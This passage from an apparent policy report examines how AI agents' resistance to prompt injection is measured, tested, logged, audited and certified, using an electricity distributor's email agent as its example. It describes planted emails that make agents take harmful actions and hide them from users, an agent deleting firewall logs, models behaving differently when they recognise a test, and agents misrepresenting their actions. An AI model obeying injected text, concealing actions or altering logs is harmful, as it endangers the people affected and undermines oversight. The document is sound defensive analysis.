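The clearest demonstration that the choice of attacks matters comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. It used AgentDojo, the same set of simulated tasks that CaMeL's designers used, and counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's planted task.

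The strongest existing attack for AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They used a random selection of the office tasks to develop the attacks and tested them on office tasks they had held back, so that they could not simply fit an attack to the examples they had seen. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and messaging environments, which they were not designed for.

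Only the attacks had changed, so a buyer who saw the first figure would have badly misjudged the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but the same thing happened with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested it against two versions of Gray Swan's automated attacker, using the same 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The earlier version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, and the newer one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, the figures were 0.39% and 18.21%. Anthropic considers the newer attacker unrealistically strong because it had trained on the test scenarios, but a determined person could also practise on a copy of the target.

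Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the published defences they examined failed against adaptive attacks, including some whose developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Progent held up better against the one adaptive attack tried on it.

A fixed set of test attacks is still worth having because it takes few resources to run and shows whether a new version of the agent has become worse at resisting known attacks. It becomes less useful as models improve, though. OpenAI has retired two of its injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them.

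### Three ways to count successes

Suppose the builder tests 20 scenarios with 50 attack attempts each, and 30 attempts succeed, 15 in each of two scenarios. The builder can report this result in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per attempt | 30 successes in 1,000 attempts | 3% |
| Rate per scenario | 2 of 20 scenarios with at least one success | 10% |
| Rate after ten attempts | Chance of at least one success in ten, averaged over the 20 scenarios | About 10% |

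All three are correct, but they omit the most useful fact. In the two weak scenarios, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, so an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If one of those scenarios is a false outage, the security of the other 18 hardly matters.

CAISI's results show why the builder should report each outcome separately. Five planted tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates varied widely. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy and very dangerous. The most elaborate task, which ended in a ransom demand for the user's files, succeeded less often, but even a low rate is serious for an outcome that severe. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

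### What a clean result proves

Suppose the builder wants to keep the outage tool in the original agent and tests the agent with 300 emails containing planted instructions. None produces an outage request, but the true success rate of such attacks could still be above zero.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. If the true success rate were above 1%, all 300 attempts would fail less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. When every attempt fails, three divided by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

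The builder's result is consistent with an attack success rate of 1%, which is not safe. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate. At 1%, that is about 10% for ten emails and 63% for a hundred. Someone who sends the distributor two emails a week would reach a hundred within a year. To cut the chance of a success in a hundred emails to 1%, the builder would need a true rate of about one in 10,000, and supporting that claim would take 30,000 attempts without a success. Automated testing can run that many attempts, but few buyers will see a report based on them.

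A test in which a few attacks succeed also leaves much uncertainty. If three of the 300 emails had worked, the measured rate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. A second builder whose product failed against one email in 300 could not reasonably claim from that result that its product was safer.

These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the builder sent each of ten emails 30 times, it learned a lot about those ten emails but little about others. In the worst case, where each email either always works or never does, the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

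The same caution applies to Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1. With all safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, and 2.7% if only the scenarios are counted. Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, which testers had originally developed against an older model. The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a similar result of zero, over 129 scenarios. Anthropic's September card gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.09% on a set of 110 scenarios without the extra safeguards, and zero with them. That is a good result for the safeguards, but it doesn't show that browser-based prompt injection has been solved.

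### An attacker who chooses

The larger difficulty is that a real attacker doesn't pick emails at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible wordings of an injected instruction, and ten always work on the distributor's agent while the rest never do. A tester who draws wordings at random will measure a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who already knows one of the ten will succeed with the first email.

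The attacker can find that wording without touching the distributor's systems, by buying the same product or renting the same model and practising on it. The distributor's staff would then see one email and no failed attempts. The attacker may not even need the same model. After a public competition described below, researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in it, and tried them on the others. They worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weaker models seldom worked on the strong ones, so a small set of attacks that beat a strong model is more useful to a builder than a large set that beat a weak one.

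Calculating the risk of repeated attacks from the success rate of a single attempt can also exaggerate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. They were probably lower because some scenarios were easy to attack and others almost never failed. That is reassuring for an operator whose agent resembles the second kind, but the distributor cannot tell from the average which kind it has.

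A measured rate therefore estimates how the agent handles one collection of attacks. It predicts how the agent will handle real attacks only if they resemble those in the collection, and attackers have good reason to use different ones.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Inviting the public to take part and paying for successful attacks can make a test more realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers disguised. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

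To count as successful, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read, and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model judged whether the message concealed it.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models look much worse when counted by scenario, with at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly steady pace throughout, so participants had not run out of ideas when the competition ended. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises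 that more capable models were not consistently more secure, which is useful for buyers who might assume that the most expensive model is the safest.

Two details of the scoring lower the published rates. First, the rates are based on all attempts, although participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Second, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final message concealed the harmful action. This condition matters more for a critical system, because an outage still cuts off a ventilator even if the agent reports it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but in about half of those cases its final message failed the concealment test.

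The attackers' work was also easier than it would be in practice, because they saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That goes a little too far, because a criminal with months to prepare might well do better than people competing for a share of $40,000.

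### Figures from the model developers

Gray Swan has since turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, a fixed test that different developers can run. Anthropic and OpenAI used it to test models they released in September 2026, and both report the average chance across scenarios that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

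OpenAI also ran its own automated attacker, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks. If the other 0.21% succeeded and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts.

| Test | System | Attacks | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Existing, then adapted to the model | Attempts | 11%, then 81% |
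| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | Written by participants with live feedback | Attempts, usually only if concealed | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 chosen from competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 chosen from competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacker | Attempts | 0.21% |
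| Anthropic's coding test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Stronger automated attacker | Attempts | 56.87%; 12.80% with injection detectors |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Developed against an older model | Attempts | 2.64%; 0% with all safeguards |

The same document therefore gives attack success rates from 0% to 56.87% for one model, so a salesperson and a critic could both quote accurate figures and leave very different impressions of its security.

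### Why the figures can't be compared

The two benchmark results are the closest to a fair comparison, and they suggest that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks better than GPT-6 Astra. But the two sets of attacks differ slightly, and so do the systems. Anthropic switched off its injection detectors but left on the classifiers that pass some requests to older models, which answered 23% of them. OpenAI supplied a version with its safeguards on. Both models also had an advantage over older ones, because no one in the competitions had yet written attacks specifically for them. Anthropic acknowledges that models used in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark for this reason, and leaves them out of its charts.

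The other rows are even less comparable because they mix attempts with groups of attempts, and fixed attacks with adaptive ones. Results also depend on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding environment, while attacks on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer screen, rising to 78.6% within 200 attempts. The scale of the earlier competitions is also misleading. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with about 1.8 million attempts, in which indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time. Comparing that rate with later results doesn't show that agents became several times safer by 2026, because the scenarios, rules and models were all different.

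Developers publish their safety information in different kinds of document. A VentureBeat comparison in June found that Anthropic and OpenAI reported injection results from different tests in their system cards, that Google divided its safety information between two kinds of report, and that Meta had no equivalent card for a closed model. The figures also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with a new card that has its own section on prompt injection. A buyer should therefore ask for results on the version it will use.

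Models can also recognise that they are in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits covered the models' general behaviour, and nobody has shown how much the effect matters for prompt injection. But a model that treats a situation as a test could be less likely to follow strange instructions than it would be in ordinary use. The distributor can reduce this risk by building its test from real contractors' emails, with their typing errors and long signatures, and changing only the planted text.

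A buyer should therefore use published figures to draw up a shortlist of defences, then run its own tests with the same attacks, tools and number of attempts for each. The results will apply only to the buyer's own agent, which is the one it has to secure.

### Lost work and false alarms

An agent that refuses every email has an attack success rate of zero but does no useful work. The tester therefore also needs to measure how well the agent handles ordinary work, by running it on several hundred past emails whose correct handling is known. The useful figures are the share of jobs it completes, the time it takes and the number of emails it passes to staff unnecessarily.

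Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly normal emails. Suppose five of the distributor's 2,000 monthly emails contain an injection, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of normal emails. It will flag about 44 emails, of which only four or five are attacks. Staff who find nothing wrong with nine out of ten flagged emails will soon stop reading them carefully, as people do with permission prompts. Checking 44 emails a month is still manageable, but at the same rate an office that receives 200,000 would get about 4,000 false alarms, which would overwhelm its staff.

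The tester should also measure how much ordinary work the agent completes during an attack, since an attacker may only want to stop it from working. If one planted sentence makes the agent reject every email in the queue, the distributor loses the use of the agent for the day, even though it took no harmful action.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version the tester attacked. The builder should rerun the fixed test set after any change to the model, the instructions, a filter or a setting. The rerun may take only a few hours of computing time. Each new tool, data source or model should also get a new adaptive test. The builder also has to watch for changes it didn't make, such as a developer's decision to route some requests to a different model.

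Some retesting should happen on a regular schedule, because attackers improve even when the agent stays the same. Gray Swan intends to update its competition results every quarter, which is a reasonable interval for testing a critical system, with an earlier test if someone publishes an attack on a similar product. Each successful attack should then be added to the fixed test set, so that testers will notice if a later update brings back the same vulnerability.

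### Whether anyone can set a pass mark

Regulators and buyers would like a number that separates safe agents from unsafe ones. The simplest candidate is a maximum attack success rate, such as 3% per attempt. It would be easy to write into a contract and would give model developers a target, and a buyer could use it to reject a new version that is less resistant to attacks than the old one.

Under a 3% limit on successful attacks, Claude Opus 5 would pass against one automated attacker, at 2.68%, and fail against another, at 90.93%. A company that chose its own tester would have a strong incentive to choose a weak one. A regulator could prevent this by testing every product against the same secret set of attacks and renewing the set often. That would make the rates comparable and would be worth doing for widely used models. A 3% rate still wouldn't be safe, because an attacker may know one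 of the attacks that succeed. An average would also let an agent pass by resisting harmless attacks while failing to stop one that causes an outage.

A stricter pass mark would allow no successful attacks that lead to any of a short list of catastrophic outcomes. A single false outage would fail the agent, however well it did on other tests. Because an agent could pass simply because the testers made little effort, the rule has to specify how much testing is required, for example two experienced testers working for ten days with full knowledge of the design, plus 30,000 automated attempts. Even then, a pass means only that this testing did not reveal a way in.

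The third approach is to require proof that a deterministic safeguard blocks the action. The tester can test this without the model, by logging in with the agent's account and submitting outage requests in every format the planning software accepts. If the software refuses them all, the wording of an email no longer matters. The tester should then look for ways round the block. The agent's account might be able to change its own permissions or write to a folder from which the planning software imports requests. There are far fewer such routes than possible emails, so a competent tester has a realistic chance of checking them all.

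This proof covers only the actions that someone thought to block, so it doesn't cover the damaged-line reports, where harm can occur without any forbidden action.

Critical systems should therefore have to meet the third standard for every catastrophic action that software can block, and the second for the rest, with a backup that works if the model fails. Success rates are best used to compare models and versions. These requirements would exclude agents that act freely on what they read, but only from actions that could kill someone or interrupt an essential service. The main objection is that this freedom is what makes such agents useful, but no test available today could show that they are safe enough to take those actions.

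The distributor can test the outage tool in an afternoon by trying to request outages from the agent's account. Testing how damaged-line reports are handled takes more work. The testers would spend their ten days trying to get one filed as routine. The distributor would separately check its backup by sending mock reports at different hours, including 3 a.m., and timing how long each one waits for a person to read it. Its board has already set a fifteen-minute limit for that wait.

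## Evidence, auditors and certificates

The distributor can time the mock reports to check whether it meets its fifteen-minute limit this month. Its NIS2 supervisor may ask the same question a year later, after an accident. By then, the builder may have replaced the model twice, and the employee who ran the tests may have left. To answer, the distributor needs records that an outside auditor can check. The auditor may be an accountant, a security specialist or a government inspector.

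### What an auditor has to see

No single company holds all the evidence. The last column of this table lists what to compare each item with, because a document describing the agent may be out of date.

| Item | Who holds it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model developer; the builder knows which version it ordered | The version that answered each request, according to the logs |
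| System instructions, the standing text in every prompt | Builder | The text that reached the model in a sample of runs |
| Tools and permissions | Builder for the tools, distributor for the account's rights | The rights set in the planning software |
| Data sources | Distributor | The sources that appear in the logs |
| Approval records | Distributor | What the planner's screen displayed at the time |
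| Test results | Developer for the model, builder for the product, distributor for its own tests | A sample of tests that the auditor repeats |
| Change history | All three | The dates of the tests |
| Logs | The builder's product creates them and the distributor keeps them | The separate records of the mail server and planning software |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models. It uses the term "configuration drift" for auditing one set of filters, tools and routing rules while customers use another. This could easily happen. Anthropic's classifier passed some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older, weaker model, and an auditor who checked only which model the builder had ordered would have missed the switch.

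### When the model developer refuses

Evidence from the model developer is the hardest to get, because the distributor's auditor has no contract with the developer and the developer may have good reasons for secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a confidentiality agreement. They want the auditor to draw an adverse inference if a company still refuses without adequate justification. Similarly, a financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

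For the distributor's agent, the auditor could assume that the model follows every instruction it reads. The claim that no email can cause an outage would still hold, because the planning software rejects the agent's requests anyway. The claim that staff hear quickly about damaged lines might fail, unless the distributor's backup works without the model. A refusal therefore undermines only the claims that depend on the model, which is another reason to prefer deterministic safeguards.

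National authorities have more power than private auditors. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75 of the AI Act lets it ask the EU's AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. These rules come from the pre-Omnibus wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

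### What a log must record

Ferguson remarked that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to imply unalterable logs. These would record who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. That is not enough for prompt injection. After a false outage, such a log would show that the distributor had authorised the agent, that its account had the necessary permission and that the request broke no limit, but it would omit the email that caused the request.

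An investigator must be able to trace the outage back to the text that caused it. A record like the following would be enough for the distributor's original agent.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Text read | Everything in the prompt at that moment, including characters that a screen does not display |
| Source | Where each passage came from, and whether the mail server could verify the sender |
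| Model and instructions | The exact version of each |
| Tool call | The outage request, with every detail the model filled in |
| Authority | The account used and the rule that allowed the request |
| Approval | The planner's name, the time and a copy of the screen, or "none" |
| Result | The planning software's reply and reference number |

The first field has to cover the whole prompt because the instruction may have come from an old job note rather than the latest email. Even a complete record doesn't prove which passage was responsible. The investigator can test this by rerunning the agent with and without the suspect email, but one rerun proves little because, as ASD's ACSC cautions, identical prompts can lead to different actions. If the agent requests the outage in 18 of 50 runs with the email and in none of 50 without it, the email is almost certainly the cause.

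The AI Act is much less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, with traceability appropriate to its purpose. This requirement will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027. The Act lists specific log fields only for certain biometric systems, although BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, presents that list as a general minimum. Operators must keep the logs for at least six months. The distributor should keep some records longer, since an instruction stored in a job record may take effect much later.

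*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 because they leave out how people delegated work and exercised oversight. The paper reads a good deal into a short legal provision, but recording these details is sound practice, because the word "approved" in a log doesn't show whether the planner studied the request for two minutes or clicked after one second.

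Teams of agents need a further record each time one agent passes work to another. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, wants regulators to require a note of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. In the demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the notification agent's log would have shown an ordinary request from its user. Only a record of the handoff could show that part of the request came from a database. Srinivasan points out that the open project OpenTelemetry has already published common formats for tracing agents, but that no law requires their use.

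### Long logs and opaque decisions

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, often repetitive or loosely structured, which makes useful information hard to find. Tools may also act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors.

The distributor's logs are harder to read than to store. If each of its 2,000 monthly emails generated 200 kilobytes of text, a year of logs would take up less than five gigabytes. To limit the reading, a reviewer can start from the few events that matter, such as outage requests and replies containing network records, and trace each one back to its source.

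The agencies also recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning. That reasoning can give an investigator a lead, but an auditor shouldn't accept it as proof, because the agencies warn that agents sometimes misrepresent what they have done.

An agent must also be unable to alter the log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update-installation agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

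### Privacy and trade secrets

The emails contain names, phone numbers and sometimes medical details, so a full log is a second copy of sensitive data that thieves could target. The GDPR requires the distributor to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as necessary. The European Union's Digital Omnibus confirms that data protection law applies to personal data that companies process under the AI Act, so the distributor can't use its duty to keep logs as a reason to keep everything indefinitely.

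Software that removes personal details from the log might also remove the planted instruction, so the distributor could instead keep two records. One would list events without the emails' text and be kept for several years. The other would hold the full text in encrypted form for perhaps a year, and two named employees would have to agree before anyone could open it. If an investigation began, the distributor would suspend deletion. The distributor should knowingly accept that it would still lose the text of any attack that went unnoticed for more than a year.

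Trade secrets are easier to protect. The auditor can read the system instructions at the builder's office and report whether they match the builder's claims, without giving the distributor a copy. The AI Act also limits what authorities can see. Under Article 74, they can obtain a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. This limit matters little for prompt injection, because an authority can't tell from the source code how readily the model follows planted instructions, and it can check the agent's permissions without the code.

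### Writing the security argument

Even with many log entries and a test report, someone still has to explain why the agent should be considered safe. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For prompt injection, each claim in the safety case should be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. The safety case should also give the evidence for each claim, the assumptions behind it and the changes that would make it no longer valid. A short safety case for the distributor's redesigned agent could contain three claims.

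| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email can cause an outage unless a planner has checked the job | The account's rights in the planning software; a tester's record of refused requests in every format | The agent cannot change its own rights, and no shared folder feeds requests into the software | Anyone changes those rights or updates the planning software |
| No email can make the agent disclose network or customer records | Proof that the reading model has no tools and no access to records; 500 replies that match the standard text | Only staff can edit the addresses in the contractor file | Anyone adds a tool, a data source or a free-text field |
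| A person reads every report of a damaged line within fifteen minutes | Timings of 20 mock reports sent at different hours | The mock reports resemble real ones, and a storm will not overwhelm the staff | The model, its instructions or the staff rota changes |

Suppose one of the 20 mock reports, sent at 3 a.m., waited 40 minutes. The third claim is then false, and this has to be recorded in the file, with the name of the person responsible for fixing the problem and a deadline. The distributor might send such reports straight to its control room, which has staff all night, and then repeat the test.

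A safety case can also end up justifying a decision that has already been made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe. The distributor can guard against this by asking someone outside the project to try to refute each claim.

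### Four ways to check the file

| Route | Who chooses the checker | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company itself | It knows the product and can repeat the check after every change | It judges its own work |
| Independent auditor | Usually the company under audit | Outside judgment and specialist skills | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Government-approved body | The company, from an approved list | The state can withdraw its approval | Slow, with few experts on agents |
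| Regulator's inspection | The regulator | Legal powers to demand evidence and impose fines | Rare, and often too late |

An independent audit can range from reading documents to monitoring every change as it happens. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of model developers. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system and take most of the company's statements on trust. They can find obvious problems but not differences between what the company writes and what it does. At the second level, which takes months, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The two highest levels are meant to expose deliberate deception, but neither was feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

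The proposal very roughly estimates that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. Some of its many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from more auditing. A distributor that pays €300,000 a year for its agent could not afford such an audit, but one audit of a model developer could serve thousands of customers. The distributor would then need an auditor only for its own tools and permissions, which is a much smaller job.

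If the distributor is an "essential" entity under NIS2, the authority can already inspect its premises and order an independent security audit, which the distributor normally pays for.

### The AI Act's route for critical infrastructure

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers carry out this assessment themselves for critical infrastructure and most other uses in Annex III. They check their own quality management and technical documentation, then sign a declaration of conformity, without involving a "notified body", an assessor that a member state has approved for this work.

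The Omnibus left this rule in place but rewrote the one for Annex I products such as medical devices. If a system falls under both annexes, the provider follows the product's own procedure, which may require a notified body. Among systems that fall under Annex III alone, the Omnibus creates categories of approved assessors only for biometric ones. A builder that wanted a notified body to certify its outage agent under the AI Act would therefore find none designated to do so.

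The best reason to require an outside assessor is that otherwise the builder sets its own limit on risk, chooses the test attacks and certifies the result. The Act is also inconsistent about when it requires one. A provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, for instance because none exist. In the same situation, the provider of an agent that can cut off electricity may assess itself.

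Opponents of mandatory outside assessment can point to the shortage of qualified assessors. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so a builder facing a wait of months for an assessor might postpone a security improvement that counts as one. Outside approval can also give false comfort. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system.

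Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure later, taking into account how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The plan is reasonable, but nobody will know how well self-assessment works unless authorities examine a sample of the files. They should start as soon as the duties apply.

In the meantime, a sensible compromise is to require outside assessment only for claims that software can enforce and whose failure could kill someone or interrupt an essential service. At the distributor, only the first claim in the file meets both conditions. A competent tester can check it in a day or two, and the result remains valid when the model is replaced. The builder could assess the other claims itself, subject to inspection.

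### What the certificates cover

Many suppliers will offer the distributor a certificate instead of a security argument. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. In July 2025, ISO published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that issue these certificates (ISO, 2025). A certificate shows that the builder has a process for judging risk, but that process may have approved the outage tool.

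A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's general controls, such as limits on who can log in to its servers. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents. A builder could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even if its agent follows instructions in any email it reads.

Even within its scope, the report is only as reliable as its auditor. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS Research, March 2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's claims that Delve, a company that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence and sent customers to firms that approved reports without proper checks. According to *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the whistleblower examined 322 of Delve's public customer pages and found identical SOC 2 controls on 321 of them. Delve denies the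 allegations and says that it supplied standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the audit opinions. *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (Kelly, 2026) warns boards that cheap SOC audits are multiplying and that boards need to question the audits' reliability.

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, comes closer to what the distributor needs. It has more than 50 controls for agents, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists among them a testing programme that covers prompt injection. According to Schellman, an accredited auditor, AIUC helps the company fix gaps and then tests the live product for injections, unsafe tool calls and other failures, after which an auditor examines the evidence.

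But the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify, including which tools and data sources. The builder could have its agent certified without the outage tool and sell it with the tool connected. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly test results as well as the annual certificate.

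### After the model changes

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months and requires technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. If the builder changes the model the day after a test, it could sell an untested system for almost three months under a valid certificate. Testing every three months is still far better than testing annually, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

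They propose that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and deployment type it depends on, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes materially. They concede that nobody has agreed on what counts as material. For an agent, a workable rule would suspend only the claims that depend on the changed part. A new model would suspend the distributor's third claim until someone repeats the tests, but the first claim would remain valid.

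The AI Act is more lenient because it doesn't count planned changes as substantial modifications. A builder might therefore write "future versions of the model" into its plan and never reassess the agent. Authorities should accept such a plan only if it lists the tests that each new version must pass.

### Who pays the auditor

AIUC writes its standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost their own insurance business money, which gives them a reason to be strict. The incentive is real but limited to the losses that AIUC insures, and a household harmed by an outage may have no claim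 under the policy.

An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want to please the client to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend separating audits from consulting, imposing a waiting period on staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. Auditors would find it hard to stay below that threshold in a field with so few large clients.

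It would be better to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Utilities could copy part of this by setting up a joint fund to select and pay auditors for the AI agents they buy.

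An auditor who faces no liability for a careless report has less reason to look closely, but one who faces ruinous liability may fill the report with caveats or refuse the job. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow established good practice and having a supervisory body that can withdraw their accreditation. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

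A buyer that relies on a bad certificate may currently have little recourse. IANS Research warns that liability and regulatory exposure may fall on the companies that trusted the certificate. The auditor's contract is usually with the builder, and the audit report may state that nobody else can rely on it. Before accepting a certificate, the distributor should ask the auditor to confirm in writing that the distributor may rely on the report, and to state the limit of the auditor's liability for its mistakes.

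## Detecting, reporting and correcting an injection

Even an agent with good test results and an honest auditor may follow a planted instruction. Suppose the distributor had kept its original agent, and on Monday an email that appears to come from a contractor makes the agent request an outage for Thursday. The distributor has to find the request, stop it, work out what else the agent did and tell the right people, in some cases within 24 hours.

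### Noticing an attack that looks like ordinary work

Security teams often find intruders by spotting a malicious file or a login from an unfamiliar country. An agent hijacked by prompt injection may produce neither, because it acts through its own valid account. Saul (2026) manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services' customers respond to incidents. In slides for a NIST workshop in May, Saul advises them to document in advance where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behaviour.

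Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. If the agent requests an outage for equipment that doesn't exist, someone may be guessing equipment numbers. But an attacker who has practised on a copy of the product may succeed on the first try, so the distributor also needs alerts for successful actions.

The most useful sign of an injection is an unusual action soon after the agent has read outside text. Ordinary software can compare each outage request with the maintenance schedule and hold any that matches no job. With about 40 requests a month, or two per working day, staff have time to investigate every mismatch. Staff should also investigate any reply to an address the agent has never used. The first warning may also come from the contractor the attacker impersonated, if the contractor knows whom to call.

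### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Switching off the agent doesn't cancel what it has already requested, so a planner should put Thursday's outage on hold in the planning software while a colleague stops the agent.

The distributor then withdraws the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other systems). Disabling the main account may not be enough, because a session can stay open and each tool may have its own key. Saul wants organisations to list these credentials before an incident. He also suggests preparing a decision tree showing what staff can isolate without halting the business and what harm doing nothing would cause.

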